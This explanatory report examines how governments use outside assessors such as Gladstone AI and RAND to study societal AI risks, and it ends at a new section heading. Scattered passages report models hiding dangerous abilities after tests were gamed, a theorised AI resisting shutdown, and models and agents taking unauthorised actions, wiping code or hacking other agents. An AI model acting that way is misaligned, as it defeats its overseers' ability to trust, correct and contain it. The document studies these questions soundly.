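# How governments use non-profits and companies to assess the major societal risks of AI

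## Why governments ask outside organisations to assess AI risks

An AI risk assessment for a government is a study of the harm that artificial intelligence could do to a country, its people or its institutions. Officials use these studies to decide what to regulate and what to prepare for. Outside assessors, including non-profit research institutes, universities, consultancies and technology firms, do much of the work. They work for a commissioning body, the department, agency or institute that asks for the assessment. They mostly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a small number of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and release.

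Officials commission these studies to try to get good evidence sooner, because it tends to arrive late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over thirty countries and international bodies, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may entrench ineffective measures, but if it waits for conclusive data, the harm may come first.

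### What a societal risk assessment covers

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a societal-scale risk as one that AI poses to large social systems, such as supply chains, finance or geopolitical stability, or to nations and other large groups if the damage would spread widely enough. Gruetzemacher and colleagues exclude self-driving cars because they do not expect the cars' failures to spread that far. Their definition sets no number for "widely enough", so deciding which risks qualify requires judgement.

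Assessing societal risks is a broader job than testing a single product for defects. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a licensed verifier's finding should apply only to one version of a system, with stated uses, users and surroundings, and not to the next version or another setting. A societal risk assessor has to generalise beyond such limits, reasoning across many models, many kinds of user and the defences that a society already has.

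Compliance auditors compare a company's conduct with a law, a standard or the company's own policy. Britain has a growing market for such checks, with 524 companies according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Even an ambitious audit of a frontier developer would leave out much of what a societal assessment normally covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes such audits, includes harms that follow directly from something a company did or failed to do. It excludes the slow loss of human skills, the transformation of the economy and a society's growing exposure to power cuts as it comes to rely on AI, none of which is caused by a single company. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists the evaluation of systems and the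 assessment of their downstream impact as separate research tasks.

### The methods

Some methods rely on what people already know. Expert judgement means asking specialists for their estimates through interviews, surveys or a formal procedure such as the Delphi method. In the Delphi method, a panel answers a series of questionnaires meant to bring its members towards consensus. Evidence synthesis means gathering and weighing existing research. In a table-top exercise, officials and experts talk through an imagined crisis while observers note where plans or powers fall short.

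Other methods produce new measurements. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a given, possibly dangerous, task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs many of these automatically, using software to mark the answers. Its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because they do not mirror the way people use a model. Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, since teams with little time or access often miss flaws. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports also rarely show what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

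In an uplift study, researchers give some people an AI model and others only conventional tools, set both groups the same task and measure the difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a primary label because the term does not specify the study's design or the direction of the effect. These studies can take weeks, and AISI does not consider them practical for every danger.

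To get from these measurements to a likely harm, an assessor needs a risk model, which is a chain of steps from an AI capability to a harm, with an estimate of likelihood and size for each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose engineers broke a nuclear accident into smaller events and gave each a probability. Suppose an attacker must get through five steps. The modeller multiplies together the chance of success at each step (given success at the earlier steps), the number of attempts a year and the damage from a successful attack. If each of the five chances is estimated at twice its true value, the result is 32 times too high. Errors in the same direction are plausible because, as Jackson and colleagues note, an AI model's skills at different steps tend to improve together.

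Nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose AI model might fail, as engineers could for nuclear reactors. Nor can anyone check forecasts of AI catastrophes against past cases, because these catastrophes have not happened. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, write that risk modellers often rely on expert judgement for numbers that tests cannot provide. They also suspect that many current risk models give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios.

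### Reasons for going outside

The most obvious reason is that governments lack AI experts. In June 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants. Only one was a frontier AI researcher, and he had paused his doctorate to join, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the unit inside the department that later became AISI. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce counted over fifty years of collective experience among its researchers and had also taken on outside partners. It was reporting on its own success, and years of experience are a crude measure, but the change suggests that a government can hire fast when a prime minister wants it to. The shortage therefore better explains why governments first turn to outside organisations than why they keep using them.

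A more lasting reason is that outside organisations have specialist knowledge that governments often lack. An assessor of biological risk has to understand both laboratory work and AI models, and the experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that people with both kinds of knowledge were especially rare. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) makes a similar point about regulators, who can order an evaluation but seldom have the expertise to design one. Few ministries could justify permanently employing a virologist, a grid engineer and an online fraud specialist for occasional questions. Governments also need assessments quickly because the best models improve from month to month. An institute with a team in place can start sooner than a department that has to recruit one, though a slow tender can cancel out the time saved.

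Governments also want to keep developers from judging themselves. The Taskforce wanted "a neutral third party" to develop the tests, since otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". This is a strong argument against self-assessment but a weaker one for using outside organisations, because a government laboratory would be just as separate from the developers, and an outside assessor may still depend on them. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public.

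Access is a large part of that control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluators have worked without access to developers' live internal systems. For example, when METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, its staff could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

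### Reasons for keeping the work inside

Secrecy is the first consideration, at least when assessing weapons risks. To judge whether a model would help a terrorist group, an assessor would like to know what the group is trying to do and where it is stuck. Intelligence services have this kind of information and do not share it. AISI describes access to such information as the particular advantage of state evaluators.

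Governments can also compel companies to cooperate with an evaluation, whereas a contractor can only ask, but governments often have not used this power. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) contrasted the European Union, whose AI Act gave the new AI Office a mandate to evaluate general-purpose models, with Britain and the United States, which relied on voluntary commitments from companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation, of which 90 allowed self-assessment and only 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing both. It concludes that governments are building the capacity to evaluate AI faster than they are requiring companies to undergo evaluation. Some American states have begun to legislate. Illinois, for instance, will require large frontier developers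 to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

A public body is accountable in ways that a consultancy is not. The Taskforce, for example, worked under ministers who answer to Parliament and was subject to its department's ordinary rules on spending and conflicts of interest. A public body also keeps what it learns, whereas contractors take their knowledge with them when a contract ends and may have no incentive to pass it on.

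### Forms of enlistment

The table lists several ways governments bring in outside organisations, with the usual terms for payment, ownership and publication. The parties can agree to different terms, and people outside the agreement often cannot find out what was agreed. Evaluations of frontier AI typically run under bespoke, confidential contracts, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

| Form | Who pays | Who owns the result | Who may publish it |
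|---|---|---|---|
| Research contract, for work the government specifies | Commissioning body | Usually the commissioning body, or the assessor with wide rights of use for the government | Usually the commissioning body; the assessor often needs its consent |
| Grant, for work the recipient proposes | Commissioning body, sometimes with a foundation | Usually the recipient; the funder may keep a right to use it | Usually the recipient |
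| Standing government-funded research centre, privately run | Sponsoring department, under a long-term contract | Varies; the government normally has wide rights of use | Usually the centre, after review by the sponsor; secret work stays closed |
| Secondment, the loan of an employee | Home organisation, host department or both | Usually the host department | Usually the host department |
| Expert panel | Commissioning body pays for support; members may receive a fee or nothing | Depends on the panel's terms | Depends on the panel's terms |
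| Voluntary agreement with a developer | Usually each side bears its own costs | Usually each side keeps its own material | Depends on the agreement; the developer may ask to review the text first |

The owner of a report does not always control its content. The British Crown owns the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and licenses it for anyone to reuse, but the independent writing team had full discretion over the content. A client can also let an assessor write freely and then not publish the result. An assessor's right to publish is therefore better evidence of independence than who owns the copyright. Close access to a company does not guarantee independence either. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and Kalkar and colleagues already report tensions over publishing the findings.

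*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as those who use their own judgement on methods and findings, and report without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Taking part in a testing exercise is not enough to meet this demanding standard. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model.

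*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) collects proposals for making assessors less dependent on developers. These include public or pooled funding, a list of assessors whom a regulator assigns in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

### Research on who should do the evaluating

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for guidance in nine industries and security systems with well-established auditing. Eight were American, including aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and the ninth was the EU's oversight of large online platforms. For each, the researchers asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Public bodies did more of this work themselves where the possible harm to third parties was large and uncertain, where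 checking a company's claims was expensive, where the information was sensitive and where a few firms dominated the market.

The researchers derive three steps from this. A government should first assess how critical an audit is, based on harm, uncertainty, cost of checking and sensitivity. It should then ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access needed. Finally, it should use the answers to choose a suitable auditor. For AI, the researchers recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle most reviews of company governance and security, along with standard tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs.

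Stein and colleagues also estimated how many staff this would require. For an AI industry worth $25 billion, matching the staffing level of American aviation oversight would take 600 to 900 people, compared with 100 to 200 for medical devices and fewer than 30 for accounting. They settle on "100s" and call their estimates rough, since an industry's size may not match the number of audits it requires.

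The study describes who audits, but by its own account it does not measure whether the audits work or establish cause and effect. Aviation, for example, ranks among the industries with heavy public involvement, yet *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about regulators who let a manufacturer certify itself. The scoring also does not settle who should audit advanced AI. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), averaged over factors such as uncertainty, potential harm and the rarity of the skills needed, company accounts score 1.43, nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, and advanced AI anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. That range is wide enough that readers who disagree about whether AI risks are modest or catastrophic can follow the same three steps and choose different auditors.

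*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares four arrangements for designing tests of AI systems. A government institute that works alone can keep its work secret and independent, but at a high cost and with little benefit to the wider field. Working with contractors adds expertise and is still easy to oversee, but takes coordination. Grants encourage experiment and replication, but with weaker quality control and less public accountability. AI developers have the most expertise but also the clearest conflict of interest.

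The memo first narrows the choice to those capable of building a given test, considering expertise, security clearance, access to the model and money. It then considers who would be fastest, who is independent enough, and whether a public body could tell if the test did not work. The answer depends heavily on the method. The memo recommends government institutes for testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, which may need classified data and deep access to the model. For an uplift study of whether a model helps novices with unclassified biology, it recommends paying several third parties, and perhaps obliging developers to build tests that others can verify.

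The advice is sensible, but some of the people who wrote it worked for organisations that could gain from such funding, including the evaluator Apollo Research and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The criteria also require a government to have some idea of how large each risk is before it decides whom to ask for an assessment, and the writers concede that nobody has studied this enough.

*Frontier AI Auditing* favours a larger role for the private sector than Stein and colleagues do, with audits that are "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". It says most governments probably can't recruit and keep enough experts to match the pace of the industry, and it argues against concentrating power over AI oversight in one institution. The two proposals agree on much, including public rules for private auditors. They differ on the most sensitive tests of the most capable models,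 which Stein and colleagues would give to a public body, accepting slower work in exchange for independence.

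## The US State Department's report from Gladstone AI

The simplest way to use an outside assessor is to pay one firm for one report, as the US State Department did with Gladstone AI, a company of four people. In the report, *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) warned of catastrophes including human extinction and called for limits on AI development far stricter than any in American law. The company released the report on 11 March 2024, two weeks after delivering it to the department.

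### The commission

Gladstone helped create the demand for its own report. Two of its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had run an AI start-up, and the third, Mark Beall, had worked on AI policy at the Defense Department. The brothers began briefing officials in 2021. Many agreed that the risks were serious but thought another department should handle them, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Late that year the brothers found a willing audience in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which tries to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. After more briefings, the bureau sought a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors.

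The bureau opened a competition on 26 October 2022 and closed it on 28 November, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. HigherGov's listing, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022), shows a single award of up to $250,000, open to American non-profits, universities and companies. The bureau wanted a comprehensive assessment of the security risks of advanced AI, including "misalignment", in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. So the bureau had accepted misalignment as a subject before the assessment began. An open competition gives some protection against favouritism, but a firm that has already briefed the bureau on the subject has a large advantage.

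The bureau offered a cooperative agreement, a kind of grant in which the funding office takes part in the work, although news reports describe a contract. Such an agreement can give the office considerable influence. In a later call for other AI work, the U.S. Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, the same office planned to advise on methods, review progress every quarter and approve the deliverables. It may have had less control over Gladstone's work.

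### From interviews to risk claims

Harris and colleagues spoke to more than 200 people over thirteen months, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security experts and "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI companies. The team chose whom to speak to rather than drawing a sample. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris explained that they already knew the field's main contributors, many personally, and looked for every important body of informed opinion, including sceptics. They also held workshops where government weapons experts challenged their analysis and recommendations.

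The report describes two kinds of risk. Weaponisation risk is the risk that people will use AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to run new weapons such as robot swarms. Loss-of-control risk is the chance that an AI system becomes so capable that its makers can no longer contain it. Harris and his co-authors argue that competition makes both worse. Companies are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI that outperforms humans in all economically and strategically relevant domains, and they have little immediate reason to spend on safety or security. Someone could steal a poorly guarded model and use it against the United States.

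The interviews are most useful as evidence of conditions inside the companies. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* reports that one employee described a "lax approach to safety", and another thought their company could not contain an AGI that it expected to build soon. Many technical staff doubted that their security would withstand a sustained effort by a skilled attacker. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one company judged that it was gaming its safety tests. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can train a model to hide a dangerous ability without removing it.

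Testimony like this can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. If the expert is right about the gamed tests, regulators cannot take test results on trust, even if gaming is rare. Gladstone named neither the employees nor their companies, so readers cannot tell whether four complaints concern four companies or one, and no company can answer a specific charge. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, shares most of the report's worries but called some of this evidence "anecdata". He wrote that a sceptic could reasonably assume that the three people behind one set of claims were the most worried of the 200. He wanted to know what percentage of those asked thought their company was unprepared.

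Anonymity has an advantage, though, because many of the worried employees expected to lose their influence over decisions if they spoke publicly, Jeremie Harris told TIME. Some former staff have since made similar complaints under their own names. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote on leaving in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Western Journal's *A Former Leader at AI Giant Warns Safety Has Taken a 'Backseat'*. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, said publicly in January 2025 that no company had a solution to AI alignment. People who resign are hardly typical employees either. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) found that most people at these companies were still confident they could steer the technology without damaging society.

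Interviews with employees can show how a company guards its models, but they are a much weaker basis for estimating the odds of catastrophe because employees, like any forecaster of AI catastrophes, have no past cases to go by. Gladstone asked some experts at frontier companies for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Egan's *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene* reports that their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and that Gladstone's report called them informal and probably biased. Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) notes that Edouard Harris later said the team had asked only "5-10" people. The question was also vague. Mowshowitz pointed out that an AI campaign that swung a presidential election might count. Some other assessors have experts score set scenarios against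 fixed criteria, which would at least have given everyone the same question.

The report's case for loss of control is mainly theoretical. It argues, for example, that an AI system with a goal would resist being turned off because it could not pursue the goal afterwards. The report acknowledges that there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. Interviews cannot test the theory, though they can usefully show that well-informed people find it persuasive.

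### The recommendations

Harris and colleagues proposed five "lines of effort", starting with temporary measures to allow time for permanent rules. In the first one to three years, the executive branch would impose interim safeguards on developers, tighten controls on the AI supply chain and set up an AI Observatory to monitor the technology. The government would also train officials, plan for emergencies and pay for safety research. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to license AI development, and make developers liable for harm under civil and criminal law. The final step was an international agreement, with an agency to check compliance.

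The most contentious proposal was to limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers would need permission to train above one threshold, and training above a higher one would be illegal. Regulators would base the thresholds on a "breakout timeline", the time someone starting from scratch would need to match the best current model. They would choose a timeline long enough for emergency planners to prepare, then work out the limits that preserve it. In the report's example, the limits are meant to make training an equivalent of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, take 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

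The table gives the thresholds in that example, with the higher ones that Mowshowitz thought realistic.

| Tier | Report's example (operations) | Mowshowitz's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 2, the lowest with obligations | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| Tier 3, where a leaked model could threaten national security | 10²⁴ | At least 10²⁵, more likely 10²⁶ |
| Tier 4, too dangerous to train for now | 10²⁵ | At least 10²⁷, more likely 10²⁸ |

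Mowshowitz used an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. This would put GPT-4, which was already on sale to the public, at about twice the level where the forbidden tier begins. President Biden's executive order on AI, then in force, only required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

According to TIME, the report also says the government should urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run or alter a model, with jail as a possible penalty. It says the government should also explore granting export licences only for chips that can reveal their use in large training runs. The report acknowledges that compute limits become less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. It therefore suggests that a new agency might block the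 publication of research that makes training more efficient, though it concedes that this could prove unworkable.

### Criticisms and replies

Krietzberg objected that the report depends on AGI, which did not exist and which many experts thought impossible, and that it ignores the harm AI was already doing. David Bader, a data scientist he interviewed, saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats, and approved of the plan to secure the supply chain. The report argues that governments can deal with both present harms and future catastrophes. This reasonably defends its scope, since the bureau had asked about security and proliferation, but it does not address the doubts about whether AGI is possible.

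Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training above a threshold without an outside shock. He also asked whether a ban on open models would send their developers to Europe, beyond the reach of American law. Edouard Harris replied that his team had spent a long time looking for alternatives, but that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. His reply explains why the team wanted a ban but doesn't address whether developers would move abroad to avoid it.

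One of the report's authors replied to Mowshowitz that the threshold figures were only examples, since any fixed number would soon go out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but predicted that people would treat the figures as proposals anyway. They would have outlawed existing products, which was likely to distract readers from the method they illustrated. Mowshowitz also thought that the report skipped the best argument against regulation, which is that governments often do it badly, and did not explain why China would join the international regime.

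Other critics questioned the authors' interests. Beall, one of the three authors, had left Gladstone to run Americans for AI Safety, a political fundraising group that launched on the day the report came out. The group was campaigning for the kind of law that the report recommends, and hoped to see one passed by the end of 2024. In VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, Jeremie Harris replied that the group was entirely independent of Gladstone, which had no say in the timing. He described the firm as a neutral source of technical analysis, without outside funding or ties to anyone with a stake in the result.

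Gladstone also had a commercial interest, because the report urges heavy spending on teaching officials about AI and the firm sells AI training. Gladstone AI (2024) describes the firm as a for-profit company that gets most of its revenue from government and deliberately avoids venture capital and donations. This kept it financially independent of the developers it was judging, but left it dependent on government customers, who may buy more advice if they are alarmed. There is no evidence that this shaped the findings. Federal Compass' *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Air Force gave Gladstone a contract worth up to $5 million in June 2025, after receiving only one offer, but the work concerned flight testing and not the action plan.

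### What the government did with it

The report's first page carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the State Department or the US government, and an official repeated this to Egan. The White House responded by praising Biden's existing order. The department had commissioned the report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, but did not tell TIME whether it had decided to do so.

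The same office later funded work on AI, though the report may not have been the reason. HigherGov's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2024) records that the office posted a $2 million call to protect AI developers against theft on 1 April 2024, three weeks after the report came out. The report had stressed the same danger, but the background section of the U.S. Department of State's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* does not mention Gladstone. The call also includes a trial at a foreign developer, whereas the report mainly concerned American ones. The office later offered $4 million for work on AI models that design molecules, and repeated that call in 2026.

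Gladstone AI appealed to Congress in June 2024 with a guide that called for hearings, licensing, liability and whistleblower protection. It noted that its recommendations overlapped with legislation already under discussion, but this does not show that legislators used the report.

The strictest recommendations had no visible effect. Congress has not created the licensing agency or banned training above a compute threshold. Federal testing of frontier models has relied on voluntary agreements, now run by CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department. President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025, as Rutgers' *AI and Data Science Landscape* (2025) records. Chip policy moved towards the report's position and then away from it. The Biden administration proposed worldwide rules on access to computing power in January 2025, but Trump withdrew them and began promoting American AI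 exports, according to the think tank CNAS (2025).

Interest in federal oversight has since revived. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI, as a significant shift in the government's approach. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own proposals for federal regulation in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal was far more specific about overriding other laws than about how to measure danger or who should assess it. The two companies' proposals fit Jeremie Harris's claim in 2024 that many company executives and staff would welcome some safeguards, but the companies could just as well have been responding to newer models and incidents as to Gladstone's work.

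### The forecasts and later events

No AI incident in 2024 had the global and irreversible effects that Gladstone had asked about. This is a weak test of the estimates, since even the highest was only a one in five chance of such an incident that year. The report also cited public statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Nvidia that AGI could arrive by 2028, which is still in the future. On weaponisation, Axios reported in February 2026 that Anthropic considered the risk low but acknowledged that AI could help people commit serious crimes, including making chemical weapons. This supports the report's claim about what models might do, but it is not evidence that an attack has happened.

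Later events give more support to the warnings about conditions inside the companies. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories were also self-selected, but they were numerous and gave their names. OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking abilities. Some of those actions caused real harm or could have done. The incidents support the employee who doubted that their company could contain what it was building. They were less severe than the report's worst case, in which humans can no longer contain an AI system at all, because the developers could still step in and investigate.

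## Assessments by RAND and the US National Academies

Besides small firms like Gladstone, American departments can turn to large non-profits that have long advised them. RAND, a research institute, has worked for the government for more than 75 years, and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine hold a charter that President Lincoln signed in 1863. RAND assessed how AI could affect American infrastructure in 2024, and the Academies assessed how it could affect biosecurity, the protection of people against dangerous organisms and toxins, in 2025. Both relied on published research and expert judgement instead of new experiments with AI models.

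### RAND's standing contract

The infrastructure study came from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It is a federally funded research and development centre, a standing institute that a private organisation operates for a government sponsor. The 2002 law that created DHS lets the department set up such centres for independent analysis. According to RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024), each task needs the consent of both RAND and DHS. RAND can therefore decline a task, but it cannot use DHS money to study a question without the department's agreement.

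In the 2023 fiscal year, DHS and its agencies put about $86 million into the centre, over 300 times the maximum Gladstone could have received. The Federal Emergency Management Agency alone provided $37 million. A standing contract on this scale lets RAND's researchers get to know the department, and the department can start a study without finding a new supplier. It also gives RAND a strong reason to please the department, since one successful study often leads to another. RAND's safeguards are a quality review of every publication and a policy of publishing whenever possible.

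The centre's advice can lead to quick decisions. In January 2022 its researchers told the Coast Guard that it could fight illegal fishing better by working with Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that maps fishing activity, and by December the two organisations had signed an agreement. RAND chose this example for its own annual report, so it doesn't show how often the centre's advice leads to such quick decisions. The conditions were also favourable, because the Coast Guard had asked a narrow question and could act on the answer by itself. The risk that AI poses to infrastructure is a much broader question, and private companies own much of that infrastructure.

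### Scoring the risks to infrastructure

The centre's 22-page study of AI and critical infrastructure, by Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy, came out in April 2024. Critical infrastructure means the systems a country cannot do without, such as power, water and transport. RAND's task was to develop a method for assessing any emerging technology and then apply it to several. *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis* (Gerstein, Espinosa and Leidy, 2024) assessed pandemics from engineered viruses, and another study in the series covered swarms of drones. A common method makes it easier for officials to compare such different dangers.

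Gerstein and Leidy drew their AI scenarios from research on smart cities, which use sensors and software to run services such as traffic and electricity. They considered how operators could use AI to monitor and control infrastructure and how adversaries could use it to attack, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)*, a summary by the American standards body NISO. Smart cities are a sensible place to study how operators might use AI because they already combine software with physical systems, but they are less useful for predicting what an attacker might do with a frontier model.

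The assessors first judge how available the technology will be, using five factors that range from scientific maturity to legal obstacles. They then judge the risk in each scenario from the threat, the vulnerability and the consequence, three terms DHS has long used. OCIA's *The Future of Smart Cities*, an earlier study by a DHS office, treats threat and vulnerability as the components of likelihood, so that risk depends on how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. The assessors repeat their judgements for later periods. RAND's *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis* on drones used three periods: the next three years, three to five years, and five to ten years. The AI study also looked ten years ahead.

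An attacker might try to corrupt the forecasts of a power company that uses AI to predict demand. prog.world's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, a retelling of the RAND study, gives grid forecasting as an example of a useful application that also gives hackers more ways in. For each of RAND's factors, the table has an illustrative question about such an attack. The questions are not RAND's own wording.

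| Factor | Question for the power company |
|---|---|
| Science and technology maturity | How accurate are the forecasts, and can software safely act on them? |
| Use case, demand and market forces | Would the system save enough money to be worth buying? |
| Resources | Does the company have the data, computers and staff? |
| Policy, legal, ethical and regulatory impediments | Would the regulator let software adjust the power supply? |
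| Technology accessibility | How easily could a small utility, or an attacker, obtain the technology? |
| Threat | Who would want to corrupt the forecasts, and do they have the skill? |
| Vulnerability | Could they get into the system, and would an engineer notice? |
| Consequence | How many people would lose power, and for how long? |

The answers change with time. In the first three years, the company might treat the forecasts as advice, and an engineer could ignore an absurd one. In five to ten years, the software might adjust the supply by itself, faster than anyone could check. The same attack would then be more likely to succeed and would do more damage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* makes the general point that AI may affect threat, vulnerability and consequence at once. An assessor who rates them one by one can easily miss this.

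The rule for combining ratings can also change how scenarios rank. Suppose an assessor rates threat, vulnerability and consequence from 1 to 5. A scenario with three 3s and a scenario with a 5, a 3 and a 1 tie at 9 if the assessor adds the ratings, but if the assessor multiplies them, the first scores 27 and the second 15. Neither kind of score is a probability. Officials can reasonably use such scores to choose which scenarios to examine first, but they would need a quantitative risk model to decide how much to spend on preventing a blackout.

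A list of scenarios, like any risk model, will leave out some accidents. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Brian Jackson (2026), applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with closely linked parts, however good the safety devices, because nobody can foresee all the ways failures will interact. Companies are now adding AI agents, which act on their own, to such systems.

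### A forecast of narrow AI

According to NISO, Gerstein and Leidy also forecast that AI would "very likely" still be narrow at the end of their ten-year period, in about 2034. They distinguished narrow AI, which handles particular tasks, from AGI and superintelligence.

Gladstone's report, released weeks earlier, had cited developers' statements that AGI could arrive by 2028. Two departments of the same government had paid for studies with nearly opposite expectations. Both studies relied on existing writing and the opinions of informed people, which could not show which expectation was right. The difference matters because a department that expects only narrow AI has little reason to prepare for a loss of control. According to prog.world, Gerstein and Leidy did mention warnings that AI systems could develop goals opposed to humanity's.

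Other RAND publications have since taken more advanced AI seriously. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges national security leaders to prepare for events that could force decisions on them this decade. Jackson discusses how countries should compete if AGI or superintelligence arrives. He also lists the danger of an AI system disrupting infrastructure to secure more power for itself, which does not fit neatly into either of the 2024 study's two kinds of use.

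The 2024 forecast has more than seven years to run and could still prove correct. Even then, it would be less reassuring than it sounds, because AI can cause harm without being AGI. Jackson collects reports of AI agents that leaked sensitive information, wiped companies' code and hacked other agents.

### What DHS did with the study

There is no documented link between the RAND study and any DHS rule or guideline. DHS published AI safety guidelines for infrastructure owners in April 2024, the same month as the study. The guidelines drew on existing government policy and an analysis by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. CISA was already a customer of RAND's centre and had provided it with about $5 million in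 the 2023 fiscal year, so it could easily have asked the researchers for help, but there is no evidence that it did.

CISA's analysis instead combined risk assessments that nine federal departments and agencies had produced themselves. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had given them 90 days. They submitted 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector, and GAO checked each against six basic activities. All 17 identified uses of AI, and 16 proposed ways to reduce the risks. But only one addressed how likely a harmful event was, and none measured the overall level of risk by combining likelihood with the size of the harm. Ten did not match any remedies to particular risks.

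The agencies blamed the deadline, the speed of change and a lack of data on how their sectors used AI. Most had also followed a DHS template that did not include likelihood. RAND's method would have filled this gap in principle, because it requires a judgement of threat and vulnerability. An expert's rating makes the guess explicit, so that others can challenge and later revise it, but it does not replace the missing data.

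GAO told DHS to improve its guidance, and DHS agreed to do so by the end of March 2025. The second round of assessments was due in January 2025, but Trump rescinded the order that month. A federal health department's online library for emergency planners lists another RAND study in the series, the one on engineered pandemics. Officials can easily find it there, but the listing is not evidence that anyone has acted on it.

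### Britain's contract with RAND Europe

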